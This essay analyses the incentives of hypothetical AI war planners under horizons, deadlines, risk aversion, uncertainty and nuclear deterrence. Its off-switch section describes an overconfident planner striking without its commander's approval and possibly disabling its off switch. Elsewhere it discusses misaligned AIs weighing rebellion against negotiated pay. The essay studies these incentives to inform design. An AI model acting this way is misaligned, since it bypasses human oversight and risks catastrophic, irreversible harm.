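A time limit can also make restraint less rewarding. Suppose two states at war decide each month whether to bomb each other's ports. If both hold back, each gets 3 points that month. If both bomb, each gets 1. If only one bombs, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Bombing earns a state more points in any single month whatever the other side does, but both sides do better if neither bombs than if both do.

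The war can continue for many months, so a state can make its restraint conditional. It holds back until the other side bombs, and then bombs every month. Let w be the weight that each side gives to next month compared with this one. If both hold back forever, each gets

3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3/(1 − w).

A state that bombs now gets 5 this month and 1 in every month afterwards, which is worth 5 + w/(1 − w). Holding back is at least as good if w is 0.5 or more. At w = 0.9, holding back is worth 30 and bombing is worth 14, so both sides have a strong reason to hold back.

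Suppose both sides know that the war will end after ten months. In the tenth month there is no future to protect, so both bomb. In the ninth, both know that the other will bomb in the tenth whatever happens, so holding back gains nothing and both bomb again. The same reasoning applies to every earlier month, so each side ends up with 10 points instead of 30. A planner with a fixed horizon is in this position even if the war continues, because nothing after the horizon counts in its score. If the enemy knows the horizon, it has no reason to hold back either. Short-sighted training has an even stronger effect, since it sets w to zero unless the overseer's approval rewards restraint.

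A random ending avoids the problem. If the planner's score has a 90 percent chance of continuing each month, it lasts ten months on average, but the planner never has a known last month to reason back from. The chance of continuing then takes the place of w, and 0.9 is well above 0.5.

People often cooperate for a while even when they know when the game will end. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) explains how this can be rational. It assumes that one player thinks there is a small chance that the other can only play tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's previous move. If the other player is in fact rational, it benefits from this belief. If it defects, it reveals that it isn't playing tit-for-tat, and both sides defect from then on. It gains 2 points once (5 instead of 3) but gives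 up 2 points in every later month in which both would have held back.

The uncertain player also has a reason to cooperate. Suppose it thinks there is a 5 percent chance that its opponent is playing tit-for-tat, and there are 100 rounds left. It can cooperate until the opponent defects and then defect from then on. Against tit-for-tat it gets 200 points more than it would from constant mutual defection, and against anyone else it loses at most 1. On average, it therefore gains at least 9 points.

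Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds with any defection has an upper limit that depends on the probability of tit-for-tat but not on the length of the game. With the payoffs used here and a 10 percent probability, their formula implies that nobody defects while more than 63 rounds remain, as long as the players don't settle into a pattern that is worse for both than another available one. A war with twelve monthly decisions is too short for this result to guarantee any cooperation. But Kreps and colleagues say their limits are loose, so cooperation could last much longer than the formula guarantees.

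Even slight uncertainty can sustain cooperation until near the end. This can happen even if both sides know that neither is bound to tit-for-tat, as long as that isn't common knowledge. (Something is common knowledge if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on.) Human governments could hardly rule out every such doubt. AI planners whose code had leaked might come closer, and each side would then have less reason to believe that the other's planner was committed to restraint.

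*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1993) reports an experiment that varied how far people could build reputations and whether they believed their opponent might be irrational or altruistic. The participants' behaviour strongly supported the reputation theory. But Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, note that players may try to look "tough" early in a game as well as "benevolent", so a planner in a long crisis with a known end might bomb a port in the first month to discourage later challenges.

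### Gambling before a deadline

A deadline for winning creates a different pressure, especially on the losing side. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, study heads of state who know more than their citizens about a foreign intervention. A leader who expects defeat to end his career may "gamble for resurrection" by prolonging or widening a losing war, because a lucky victory would save his career and other people would bear most of the extra losses. A planner has no career to save, but it can have the same incentive if its objective scores all failures the same.

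Suppose that the enemy has taken the island and the government's planner has one month left to retake it. Fighting on as before has a 0.05 chance of success. A wider attack has a 0.20 chance of success, but also a 0.30 chance of causing a catastrophe such as a nuclear war. Victory scores 1 and defeat scores 0. If catastrophe also scores 0, fighting on is worth 0.05 and the gamble is worth 0.20, so the planner gambles. If catastrophe scores −10, the gamble is worth

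0.20 × 1 + 0.30 × (−10) = −2.80,

and the planner fights on. The choice changes at −0.5, so the planner will gamble unless its objective treats a catastrophe as at least half as bad as victory is good.

The timing of the gamble depends on the deadline. Suppose ten months remain, fighting on has a 5 percent chance of success each month, and the planner can gamble once, in any month, after which the war is over. If defeat and catastrophe both score 0, its best plan is to fight on for nine months and gamble in the tenth if it hasn't won, because it loses nothing by waiting. It has a 63 percent chance of reaching the last month without a victory, so the risk of catastrophe is 19 percent. Without the deadline, it would keep postponing the gamble. In a real war the enemy might not allow that, because the collapse of the planner's army would also act as a deadline.

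Deadlines also make slow methods less likely to succeed when nobody is losing. A blockade with a 10 percent chance of forcing a settlement each month has a 72 percent chance of working within a year, but only 27 percent within three months. If an assault has a 60 percent chance of working at once, a planner that considers only the chance of success will choose the blockade if it has a year and the assault if it has three months. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence*, deadlines pushed at least one language model towards escalation.

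### A horizon and a deadline in the same war

An order such as "finish this by the end of October" could mean either a horizon or a deadline. Suppose two planners face the ten-month war to retake the island, and both subtract 40 points for a catastrophe. The planner with a deadline scores 100 if it retakes the island at any time in the ten months. The planner with a horizon scores 10 for each of those months in which its government holds the island, including the month in which it retakes it. Victory in the first month is worth 100 to both.

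In the last month, victory is worth 100 to the planner with the deadline. Fighting on scores 5 and the gamble scores 20 − 12 = 8, so it gambles. To the planner with the horizon, victory is worth only 10. Fighting on scores 0.5 and the gamble scores 2 − 12 = −10, so it fights on. It wouldn't have gambled earlier either. A catastrophe penalty of 11 would be enough to stop the planner with the horizon from ever gambling, while the planner with the deadline needs a penalty of at least 50. The planners differ because the horizon lowers the value of victory as the end approaches, whereas the deadline leaves that value unchanged and removes the alternatives to gambling.

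A score based only on who holds the island on the final day sets both a planning horizon and a deadline, so it still creates pressure to control the island by then. A ceasefire that fixes the front line on a set date can put similar pressure on human armies. Chinese forces launched a major offensive at Kumsong in July 1953, two weeks before the Korean armistice made the front line the basis for the new boundary.

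A horizon can also leave harm out of the planner's score. Suppose the 40 points of damage from a catastrophe would fall evenly over ten years. The planner with the ten-month horizon would count only a third of a point for each month left, and it would gamble once four months remained. Its designers could prevent this by counting losses after the horizon but not gains. The planner would then need to forecast the damage from a wider war over many years, even though its score would ignore any gains from victory after the tenth month.

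## Does uncertainty make an optimizing planner cautious?

A war planner rarely knows how an attack will turn out, what the enemy intends, or exactly what its own government wants. Each of these uncertainties can give it a reason to hold back. The planners discussed so far that count losses compare average outcomes, so they score a sure gain of 50 points the same as an even chance of 100 or nothing, though most people would take the sure gain.

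### Preferring a sure result

An agent is risk-averse if it prefers a sure result to a gamble with the same average. A designer can make a planner risk-averse by giving it a concave score, in which each extra unit adds less than the one before. Suppose the score is the square root of the share of the island that the planner's government gets. A guaranteed half scores 0.71, while an even chance of everything or nothing scores 0.5. A war with a 0.6 chance of winning the whole island, and otherwise nothing, scores 0.6, the same as a guaranteed 36 percent. This planner would accept any settlement above 36 percent even if fighting cost nothing, whereas one that compared average shares would require more than 60 percent. Risk aversion therefore widens Fearon's bargaining range.

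Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes training AI agents to be risk-averse about resources such as money and computing power. It builds on proposals from 2025 to make deals with AI systems that may have the wrong goals. An AI that valued resources in proportion to their amount, and gave itself an even chance of taking over the universe, would cooperate only for more than half the universe. Forethought recommends constant absolute risk aversion instead, in which the score for wealth w is

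u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

and a larger α means more caution. The score never exceeds 1, so the universe is worth barely more than a few hundred dollars. Suppose that α is 0.01 per dollar, and that the AI puts its chance of a successful rebellion at 50 percent and the chance that humans would pay it as promised at 51 percent. It would then cooperate for about $394.

A war planner with a score like this would prefer a 51 percent chance of a decent settlement to a 50 percent chance of total victory. But if it were 99 percent sure that a disarming strike would work, it would strike unless it was even surer of the settlement. Forethought accepts that its scheme would not restrain an AI that was nearly certain of winning. It also warns against setting α too high, because the AI might then prefer a near-certain theft of $10 to working for a larger payment it might not get.

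Even mild risk aversion changes the choice in the island example if it applies to the whole score. With α at 0.0005 per point, a 1 in 1,000 chance of nuclear war counts as a loss of 22 points instead of 5 (assuming the nuclear risk is independent of who ends up with the island). Local defence falls from 65 points to 47, so negotiation, at 57, now ranks first. The planner accepts a 40 percent chance of losing the island, instead of 20 percent, to avoid a 1 in 1,000 chance of nuclear war.

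It is still unclear whether training can reliably make a model risk-averse. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* describes training a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on low-stakes gambles and testing it at astronomically high stakes. The model's caution carried over only partly. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote a description of a risk-averse character and trained four open models to behave as if it were always in their prompts. They then removed features of the usual test, for example by placing the decision inside a larger document. The best versions of the two Qwen models chose the intended option 90 and 95 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 percent for models trained directly on gambles. On the two Gemma models, direct training did as well or better, and the larger Gemma model was too cautious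 on every question close to the point of indifference.

The Gemma models' caution carried over strongly to computing time, but more weakly to lives saved and to another person's money. This is a problem for war planning, since a planner gambles with other people's lives and equipment. Forethought considers it useful for an AI to be more cautious with its own resources than with other people's. It compares risk-averse AIs to hedge fund traders, who are careful with their own money but whose bonuses encourage them to take more risk with the fund's. A planner trained and paid this way could avoid risking its own pay and still take bold risks with the fleet.

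Without such training, recent models are moving towards comparing averages. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered models either a sure number of tokens or a 50 percent chance of 20. A model that compares averages should switch to the gamble when the sure amount falls below 10. GPT-4.1 switched at about 7.6, while GPT-5.6 switched at 9.5, which the researchers count as perfectly neutral. The researchers think newer models are more consistent because these models calculate expected values. Many did so even when the scenario mentioned legal or moral constraints. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, and Opus 5.5 often refused to choose at all. All the gambles had even odds, so the results are little evidence of how these models would treat a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. Answers about lotteries also may not predict what a model will do when it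 acts for itself.

Risk aversion has no effect on the success-only planner because its score has only two values, so it always ranks plans by their probability of success. A planner with a threshold for victory can prefer more risk, as a losing planner does before a deadline. If holding half the island counts as victory and the government holds 40 percent, the planner will give that up for a 20 percent chance of holding 60 percent and an 80 percent chance of holding nothing, even though the gamble yields only 12 percent on average.

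### Waiting to learn more

A planner that is not risk-averse can still have a reason to wait. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied decisions about developing wild land. Development can't be undone, but waiting lets people decide later, when they know more about what the land is worth. A calculation that ignores this chance to learn undervalues leaving the land alone. Economists call the amount it leaves out quasi-option value. According to the OECD, quasi-option value requires uncertainty, an irreversible choice, and an opportunity to learn more.

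Few decisions are harder to reverse than a missile strike. Suppose enemy ships are gathering near the island and are equally likely to be preparing an invasion or holding an exercise. Intelligence will settle the question in a week, but a strike then would be slightly less effective.

| Policy | If an invasion is coming | If it is an exercise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike now | −20 | −40 | −30 |
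| Never strike | −80 | 0 | −40 |
| Wait a week, then strike only if an invasion is coming | −30 | 0 | −15 |

A planner that compares only the first two rows will strike. Adding the third row improves its score by 15 points and usually avoids a needless attack. But the third row is a plan with a branch, so software that ranks fixed sequences of moves won't include it.

A planner that values only holding an island gains nothing by waiting to see whether nearby ships are invading or exercising, because it doesn't count attacking a harmless exercise as a loss. Suppose the two are equally likely. If an invasion is coming, the government holds the island with probability 0.90 by striking now and 0.85 by striking in a week. If the ships are only exercising, the island is safe either way. Striking now then has a 0.95 chance of success and waiting has a 0.925 chance, so the planner strikes.

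Doubt about the enemy can also make a planner that weighs all the harms of war more aggressive. It would leave the ships alone if it were sure they were exercising, but if it had to decide today, it would strike once it put the chance of an invasion above 40 percent. Waiting helps only if the information arrives in time, and losing an island is also hard to reverse. If a planned invasion had more than a 60 percent chance of starting within the week, striking now would again be the best choice in the table. The enemy may have the same reason to hurry, and since governments hide their intentions, a week of watching may not show whether it plans to invade.

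### A planner unsure what its commander wants

A planner can also learn from the people it works for. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot's goal is to do whatever is best for a human, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. Let U be the action's value to the human, and let being switched off be worth 0. A human who never makes mistakes allows the action only when U is positive, so waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0). Acting without asking is worth the average of U, which can't be higher.

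Suppose a planner is considering a strike on an enemy port. It thinks there is a 0.7 chance that its commander would value the strike at +40 and a 0.3 chance that he would value it at −60, because many civilians live near the docks and nobody has told the planner how much they count. Striking without asking is worth

0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 60 = 10.

If the planner asks before striking, the commander will approve only if he values the strike at +40. The chance of that is 0.7, so asking is worth 0.7 × 40 = 28, which is 18 more than striking without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by deferring to a human who decides this way, and strictly gains if it thinks the action's value to that human could be either positive or negative.

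The gain from asking permission shrinks as the planner becomes more certain. Suppose that the commander makes the right decision 90 percent of the time. A planner that is 70 percent sure he would like the strike gets 23.4 by asking and only 10 by striking without permission. A planner that is 95 percent sure gets 33.9 by asking and 35 by striking without permission, so it strikes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. But an overconfident war planner would see its commander the way the car sees the toddler. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) repeats the warning about robots that are too certain. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's choice for any pattern of beliefs and human error, and finds that the choice depends on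 only five statistics.

Asking also helps only if the commander judges each proposal on its merits. If automation bias leads him to approve everything, asking is worth 10, the same as acting. A planner that would lose more than 18 points by waiting for an answer also has no reason to ask.

Designers can't solve this by making the planner as unsure as possible about its objective, because an underconfident robot is ineffective. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, encouraging a robot to defer reduced its performance more when it had more actions to choose from, and a war planner may compare thousands. In their model, the human's decision is also the only source of information about the objective. A planner that could learn its commander's wishes from old memoranda might disable its off switch first, then read them and decide for itself. The success-only planner takes its objective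 as given, so it has nothing to learn about it. It defers only to a commander who never makes a mistake by the planner's own standard, and rejecting a strike because of the civilians counts as a mistake by that standard.

### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

A planner can also become overconfident just by searching for the best plan. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that if a decision maker estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, it will usually turn out worse than expected. This happens even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average, because an option is more likely to be chosen when its value is overestimated.

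*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a two-line proof that compares the plan that looks best with the plan that really is best. The plan that looks best has at least as high an estimate and no higher a true value, so its estimate minus its true value is at least as large as the other plan's. Because the estimates are unbiased, that difference averages zero for the plan that really is best, so it must average zero or more for the plan that looks best.

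Suppose a planner can escalate in 100 ways, each truly worth −5, or do nothing, which is worth 0. Its estimate of each plan's value has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10. The highest of 100 such errors is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above zero, so the best-looking plan appears to be worth about −5 + 25 = +20. The planner therefore escalates and, on average, ends up about 25 points below its forecast.

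| Plans considered | Average estimate for the best-looking plan | Chance that it looks better than doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | 31% |
| 3 | +3 | 67% |
| 10 | +10 | 97.5% |
| 30 | +15 | over 99.9% |
| 100 | +20 | over 99.9% |

No plan in the table is worth choosing, but a planner that searches widely almost always finds one that seems to be. Worse information makes the planner less cautious. If the standard deviation of the error were 20, the highest estimate among the 100 plans would be about +45.

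The case is artificial because the plans are all equally bad and the errors are independent. Errors are often shared, for instance when every plan relies on the same estimate of the enemy's air defences. Smith and Winkler expect this to reduce the average disappointment. If three quarters of the error variance came from a shared error, the best-looking plan would still appear to be worth about +7.5 on average. Real differences between plans also reduce the disappointment, but less than Smith and Winkler first reported. In their example of three options whose true values are spaced one standard deviation of the error apart, their 2007 correction raised the average disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 standard deviations.

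Their remedy is to treat each estimate as a noisy measurement and combine it with what the planner knew beforehand. Suppose that experience suggests escalatory plans are worth −5 on average, and that their true values vary around this with a standard deviation of 4. If both the true values and the errors follow normal distributions, Bayes' rule gives

corrected value = −5 + (4² / (4² + 10²)) × (estimate + 5).

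The fraction is about 0.14, so the correction removes most of the apparent advantage. The plan that looked worth +20 is now worth about −1.6, so the planner does nothing. It would escalate only if some plan appeared to be worth more than about 31, which would happen by chance about once in 70 such searches.

The correction shrinks the estimates for all 100 plans by the same proportion, so their order doesn't change. It changes the decision because the value of doing nothing was known exactly and isn't shrunk. A reader of the LessWrong forum post *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* made a similar point with ten boxes of gold coins. One box was accurately labelled 50. The other nine had labels that could be off by up to 19, and the highest of these labels was 60. Each of the nine held 45 coins, so the box labelled 50 was the best choice. In a real crisis, the value of doing nothing is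 uncertain too, because the enemy may attack anyway.

Several readers of *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, doubted that anyone would know what to assume beforehand, and Ben-Haim raises the same question. A planner that assumed escalatory plans were worth 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 10, would cut the top estimate only from +20 to +10 and would still attack. The post describes Smith and Winkler's method as hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which lets a planner estimate the starting assumptions from the plans themselves. The 100 estimates would average about −5, with a spread of about 10, which is what the errors alone would produce. The planner could therefore infer that the plans were nearly all alike and nearly all bad. A commander who saw only the top five estimates, between about +12 and +20, could not infer this.

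Officers could also ask a second team to estimate the winning plan's value from scratch. The new estimate would average −5, but the officers would have to use it alone, because averaging it with the first would give +7.5. If the second team relied on the same faulty picture of the enemy's air defences, it would repeat that part of the error.

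## Does deterrence reward restraint?

Each of the island planner's options carries a fixed chance of nuclear war, but in a real crisis much of that chance depends on how the enemy responds to what the planner does. Deterrence means keeping an opponent from acting by making them expect to lose more than they would gain. The government wants to deter a landing on the island, while the enemy wants to deter attacks on its mainland. A planner that accounts for the enemy's response will often do better by holding back, although the same reasoning sometimes favours a threat or a fast, heavy attack.

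### Why winning no longer protects a country

The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), distinguishes the power to hurt an enemy from the power to defeat it. Until nuclear weapons, an army usually had to win before it could destroy the other side's cities, so winning also protected its own side's cities. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989) that this no longer holds when both sides have second-strike capability, meaning forces that can survive an attack and still retaliate with unacceptable damage. A state can then win every battle and still have its cities destroyed.

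In the island example, attacking across the theatre is more likely to succeed than local defence, but the improvement is worth only 15 points. If the government would lose 5,000 points from retaliation, a 0.3 percent chance of it cancels the whole gain, even before the planner counts the attack's other downsides. In *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, Schram (2025) calls a deliberate nuclear strike on an enemy with second-strike capability "tantamount to suicide" and thinks no state would order one unless its existence were at stake.

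The success-only planner is much harder to deter, because it would hold back only if retaliation would make it lose the island. Even if retaliation always did, the chance of retaliation would have to exceed 16 percent before local defence scored better than the theatre-wide attack. Missiles that would deter any ordinary government might therefore not deter this planner.

### A threat needs an assurance

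Schelling points out that a threat works only if the victim expects compliance to prevent the harm. Suppose that complying would cost the enemy 60 points and punishment would cost it 100. Let t be the chance of punishment it expects if it defies the threat, and s the chance it expects if it complies. Defiance then costs 100t and compliance costs 60 + 100s, so the enemy complies only if

t − s > 0.6.

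A planner that punishes 90 percent of defiance but also attacks 40 percent of enemies that comply fails this test, since the difference is only 0.5. A planner that punishes 70 percent of defiance and never attacks after compliance passes it. If the planner would attack either way, even a frightening threat gives the enemy no reason to comply. The success-only planner has this problem, because an enemy that knows the planner's objective also knows that withdrawing the landing fleet won't protect the depots and radars.

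The enemy also has to receive the message. Schelling's *The Art of Commitment* describes how China seriously tried to warn in 1950 that it would enter the Korean War if the Americans occupied all of North Korea. The Americans either missed the warning or didn't believe it. China then sent its army in secretly, which gave it a great tactical advantage but no chance of deterring the advance. Schelling thinks an early, conspicuous entry might have persuaded the UN command to stop around Pyongyang. A planner judged on battlefield results would prefer the secret entry.

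Promises of restraint face the commitment problem that Powell describes. An aggressive state could pretend to be restrained until advanced AI had given it a large advantage, so a promise reassures its rivals only if even an aggressive state would lose more than it gained by breaking it. The state's intentions may also change with its leaders. *Demonstrating Restraint* therefore considers "foreclosure guarantees", measures that would make it difficult or impossible for the state to use its advantage to threaten its rivals' survival. A government that promised to keep its planner restrained would face similar doubts, since it could quickly rewrite the planner's objective.

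### When one more step pays

A state can't easily persuade an enemy with second-strike capability that it will start a nuclear war on purpose. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) describes a threat that leaves something to chance. In this kind of threat, known as brinkmanship, the state takes a step, such as stopping the enemy's ships, that creates some risk of a war neither side wants, and the enemy can end the risk by yielding.

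Let G be the planner's gain if the enemy yields, and q the chance that it yields. If the enemy holds out, there is a risk r of a disaster that costs D. Otherwise the planner is back where it started. The step is worth

qG − (1 − q)rD

on average. This is positive only if

q > rD/(G + rD).

With G = 100, r = 0.02 and D = 5,000, the enemy must yield more than half the time. The table gives the required chance of yielding at other levels of risk, with D still at 5,000.

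| Risk of disaster if the enemy holds out | Required chance of yielding, G = 100 | Required chance of yielding, G = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5% | 1% |
| 0.005 | 20% | 5% |
| 0.02 | 50% | 17% |
| 0.05 | 71% | 33% |
| 0.15 | 88% | 60% |

Leaving disaster out of the objective sets D to zero, and the planner then takes any step that has some chance of working.

The gain in a real crisis may be smaller than the island's full value. Local defence already scores 65 with all costs counted, so making the enemy give up without a fight could add at most 35 points. A risk of 0.02 would then be justified only if the enemy yielded at least 74 percent of the time.

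The condition also assumes that yielding ends the danger. That is roughly true of a blockade, but a missile strike may start a wider war before the enemy has time to yield. If the risk applies whatever the enemy does, the step is worthwhile only if q is greater than rD/G. With the original numbers that ratio is 1, so the strike isn't worthwhile even if the enemy is certain to yield.

A planner should also learn from a step that fails. Suppose it thinks there is a 75 percent chance the enemy is bluffing, that a bluffing enemy yields to any given step 80 percent of the time, and that a determined enemy never yields. The first step has a 60 percent chance of working, so it is worth taking. If the enemy holds out, the chance that it was bluffing falls to 37.5 percent, and a second step has only a 30 percent chance of working, so the planner should stop. If it kept assuming 60 percent, it would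 keep taking steps, and twenty steps against a determined enemy would carry a 33 percent chance of disaster.

The best threat is usually the smallest one that works. Suppose the planner demands something the enemy values at 60, the enemy would lose 5,000 in a disaster, and there is a 20 percent chance it will never yield. An enemy willing to yield will do so once the risk of disaster, r, exceeds 60/5,000, or 0.012. The planner gains about 68 points on average from a risk just above 0.012. Raising the risk further shrinks that gain, to zero at 0.08, because the added danger doesn't make the enemy any more likely to yield.

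Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) put numbers into a model of brinkmanship in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and concluded that the two sides probably came very close to the brink. It is harder to estimate the chance that an opponent will yield during a crisis than sixty years later, and a planner that overestimates that chance will take steps it should have refused.

### How much force to bring

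In the condition above, a larger army matters only through the risk it creates. *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (Powell 2015) adds that using more force puts more pressure on the enemy but also makes disaster more likely, a trade-off leaders have faced in some real crises. Its main result is that a challenger uses less military power when the defender is more likely to be the more determined side.

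A calculation much simpler than Powell's model shows why. Let z be the chance that the defender is determined and never yields, and let f be the share of its forces that the challenger sends. A less determined defender yields with probability √f, which is worth 100 to the challenger. Against a determined one, sending everything carries a 0.02 chance of a disaster costing 5,000, and sending less reduces the risk in proportion. The challenger's expected gain is

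(1 − z) × √f × 100 − z × f × 100.

The challenger does best by sending all its forces if z is 1/3, a quarter of them if z is 1/2, and only about a ninth if z is 0.6. A planner that uses this calculation becomes more restrained as its opponent looks more determined.

Governments may therefore look for ways to use force without adding much risk. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a state can use conventional threats to coerce a nuclear-armed enemy if, among other things, it has a limited option that can succeed militarily without escalating the conflict further than the state wants.

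Schram disagrees with Powell's assumption that more conventional force always adds to the nuclear risk. In his model, a war can turn nuclear through an accident, a misread warning or an attack that damages the enemy's command system, and each becomes more likely the longer the fighting lasts. Evenly matched armies fight longer. If p is the defender's chance of winning a conventional war, n measures how readily the war turns nuclear, and α measures how quickly it ends by conventional means, the chance that it ends in a nuclear exchange is

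np(1 − p)/(α + np(1 − p)).

With n = 0.1 and α = 1, this is 2.4 percent for an even fight and 0.5 percent if the defender has a 95 percent chance of winning. A planner that put a high priority on avoiding nuclear war might therefore send far more force than it needed to win.

Schram uses this to explain why the Soviet Union put down the Hungarian uprising of 1956 with such heavy force despite the risk of a confrontation with the West. By 3 November, 30,000 Soviet troops had invaded and were surrounding Budapest, and eight days later they had won. He suggests the same motive for India's decisive actions in Kashmir in 2019. Other motives could explain both cases, and his model leaves out the possibility that a larger opening attack is itself more likely to start a nuclear war, which he leaves to future research. That possibility matters for the island because, if strikes on the enemy's mainland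 made n more than about five times as large, a quick, lopsided war would be more dangerous than a long, even one.

### Violence below the nuclear level

Deterrence may also make small wars safer to fight. In 1965 the political scientist Glenn Snyder argued that if both sides are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, each has less to fear from violence at lower levels. This became known as the stability–instability paradox, and Powell's model gives it a formal basis. Pakistani forces occupied positions on India's side of the Line of Control in Kargil in 1999, a year after both countries had tested nuclear weapons. India fought to recover the ground but kept its aircraft on its own side of the line. Schram treats Kargil as a case of restraint between nuclear powers.

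The brinkmanship condition implies the same thing. If a step carries a 0.001 risk of disaster and could win 100 points, it is worth taking when the enemy has more than a 5 percent chance of yielding. A planner that judges each step separately could therefore approve a long series of small raids. Against an enemy that never yields, 100 such raids would carry about a 10 percent chance of disaster.

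Restraint can encourage an enemy to take advantage of it. In Schram's model, a defender deters an attack only if war would be bad for the attacker and the defender would be willing to fight. Nuclear risk makes war worse for the attacker, but it also makes the defender less willing to fight. Suppose each side values the island at 100 points and loses 5,000 in a nuclear war and 150 per unit of time spent fighting, with α = 1. The attacker holds back only if the defender's chance of winning is at least 100/(150 + 5,000n), while the defender will fight only if that chance is at least 1 − 100/(150 + 5,000n).

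| Nuclear risk, n | Chance of winning that makes the attacker hold back | Chance of winning that makes the defender fight | Chance of winning needed for deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

For example, a defender with a 0.60 chance of winning can't deter the attack without nuclear weapons. A small nuclear risk makes the attacker hold back. But at a risk of n = 0.04, the defender would rather lose the island than fight, and an attacker that knows this can take it unopposed. Schram finds that nuclear risk is more likely to undermine deterrence in this way when neither side values the territory very much. He also finds that more nuclear risk means fewer wars overall, partly because defenders concede more often.

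A planner that weighs all the harm from fighting can therefore be easier to exploit than the success-only planner, which always fights. Governments that notice this may want their planners to appear more willing to fight than the planners' objectives justify.

### Commitments to retaliate

Retaliation poses a problem for any planner that looks only at future consequences. After a nuclear attack, retaliating won't bring back destroyed cities and may provoke further strikes. An enemy that expects the planner to reason this way has less to fear from attacking. A government can address this by committing in advance to retaliate, through standing orders or by making retaliation partly automatic.

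The Soviet Union built such a system, called Perimeter. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that experts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. In most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders. Horowitz also describes how a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American attack in 1983, and the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction instead. A fully automatic commitment to retaliate would not have included an officer who could make that judgment.

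The commitment to retaliate doesn't have to be absolute. If an enemy would gain 100 points by attacking and lose 5,000 to retaliation, it should hold back once it thinks the chance of retaliation is above 2 percent. Making retaliation certain would add little deterrence, while a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm each year would give the government an expected loss of 5 points a year.

Schelling's chapter on commitment gives another reason to show resolve. States judge one another's threats by what happened to earlier ones, so if a government gives way over one place, other states may not believe its threats elsewhere. He writes that if the United States let the Soviet Union take California, it could not persuade the Soviets that the same principle didn't apply to Oregon or Florida. Suppose that a government that lost the island dispute would also lose 100 points in other disputes. This has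 the same effect on the brinkmanship condition as adding 100 points to G, so at a risk of 0.02 the enemy must yield only a third of the time instead of half.

A planner that counts reputation in every dispute can justify almost any war. Schelling warns that governments partly create commitments to defend places by what they say. In his example, the West treated China as though it were as vital to the Soviet Union as Soviet territory, which helped oblige the Soviet Union to defend it. An objective that gives a large reputational value to every reef and airfield would create similar obligations for the planner's own side.

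### Could one side disarm the other?

The reward for restraint depends on the enemy being able to retaliate. *The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) argues that technology is making that ability less certain. States have protected their nuclear weapons mainly by hardening them, for example in concrete silos, and by hiding them. More accurate weapons make hardening less effective, and better remote sensing makes hiding harder. Lieber and Press conclude that deterrence is neither automatic nor permanent, and they advise the United States to improve its ability to destroy enemy nuclear forces.

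A first strike must be extremely reliable to remove the danger entirely. The table shows an attack on 100 missile launchers, each with the same independent chance of being destroyed. In the last column, the attacker loses 1,000 points for each surviving launcher, up to 5,000, which is also what it would lose if the enemy struck first.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that at least one survives | Chance of an enemy first strike above which attacking first costs less |
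|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | over 99.9% | 99% |
| 97% | 3 | 95% | 57% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% | 20% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% | 2% |

If even one surviving launcher would mean losing 5,000 points, the theatre-wide attack would be worthwhile as a way of holding the island only if the chance of any launcher surviving were below 0.3 percent. The attack would then need about a 99.997 percent chance of destroying each launcher. Failures that affect many launchers at once, such as a lost communications link, would make this even harder to achieve.

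Fear can cause a war even when a first strike is not reliable enough to be worthwhile otherwise. An attacker that could destroy each launcher 99 percent of the time would have little reason to strike in peacetime. In a crisis, though, it would do better to attack if it thought the enemy was more than 20 percent likely to strike first. The enemy can make the same calculation, and each side's fear then adds to the other's. Schelling's remedy was to make both sides' retaliatory forces secure. A planner that weakened the enemy's ability to retaliate could make its own country less safe, even if it never intended to attack.

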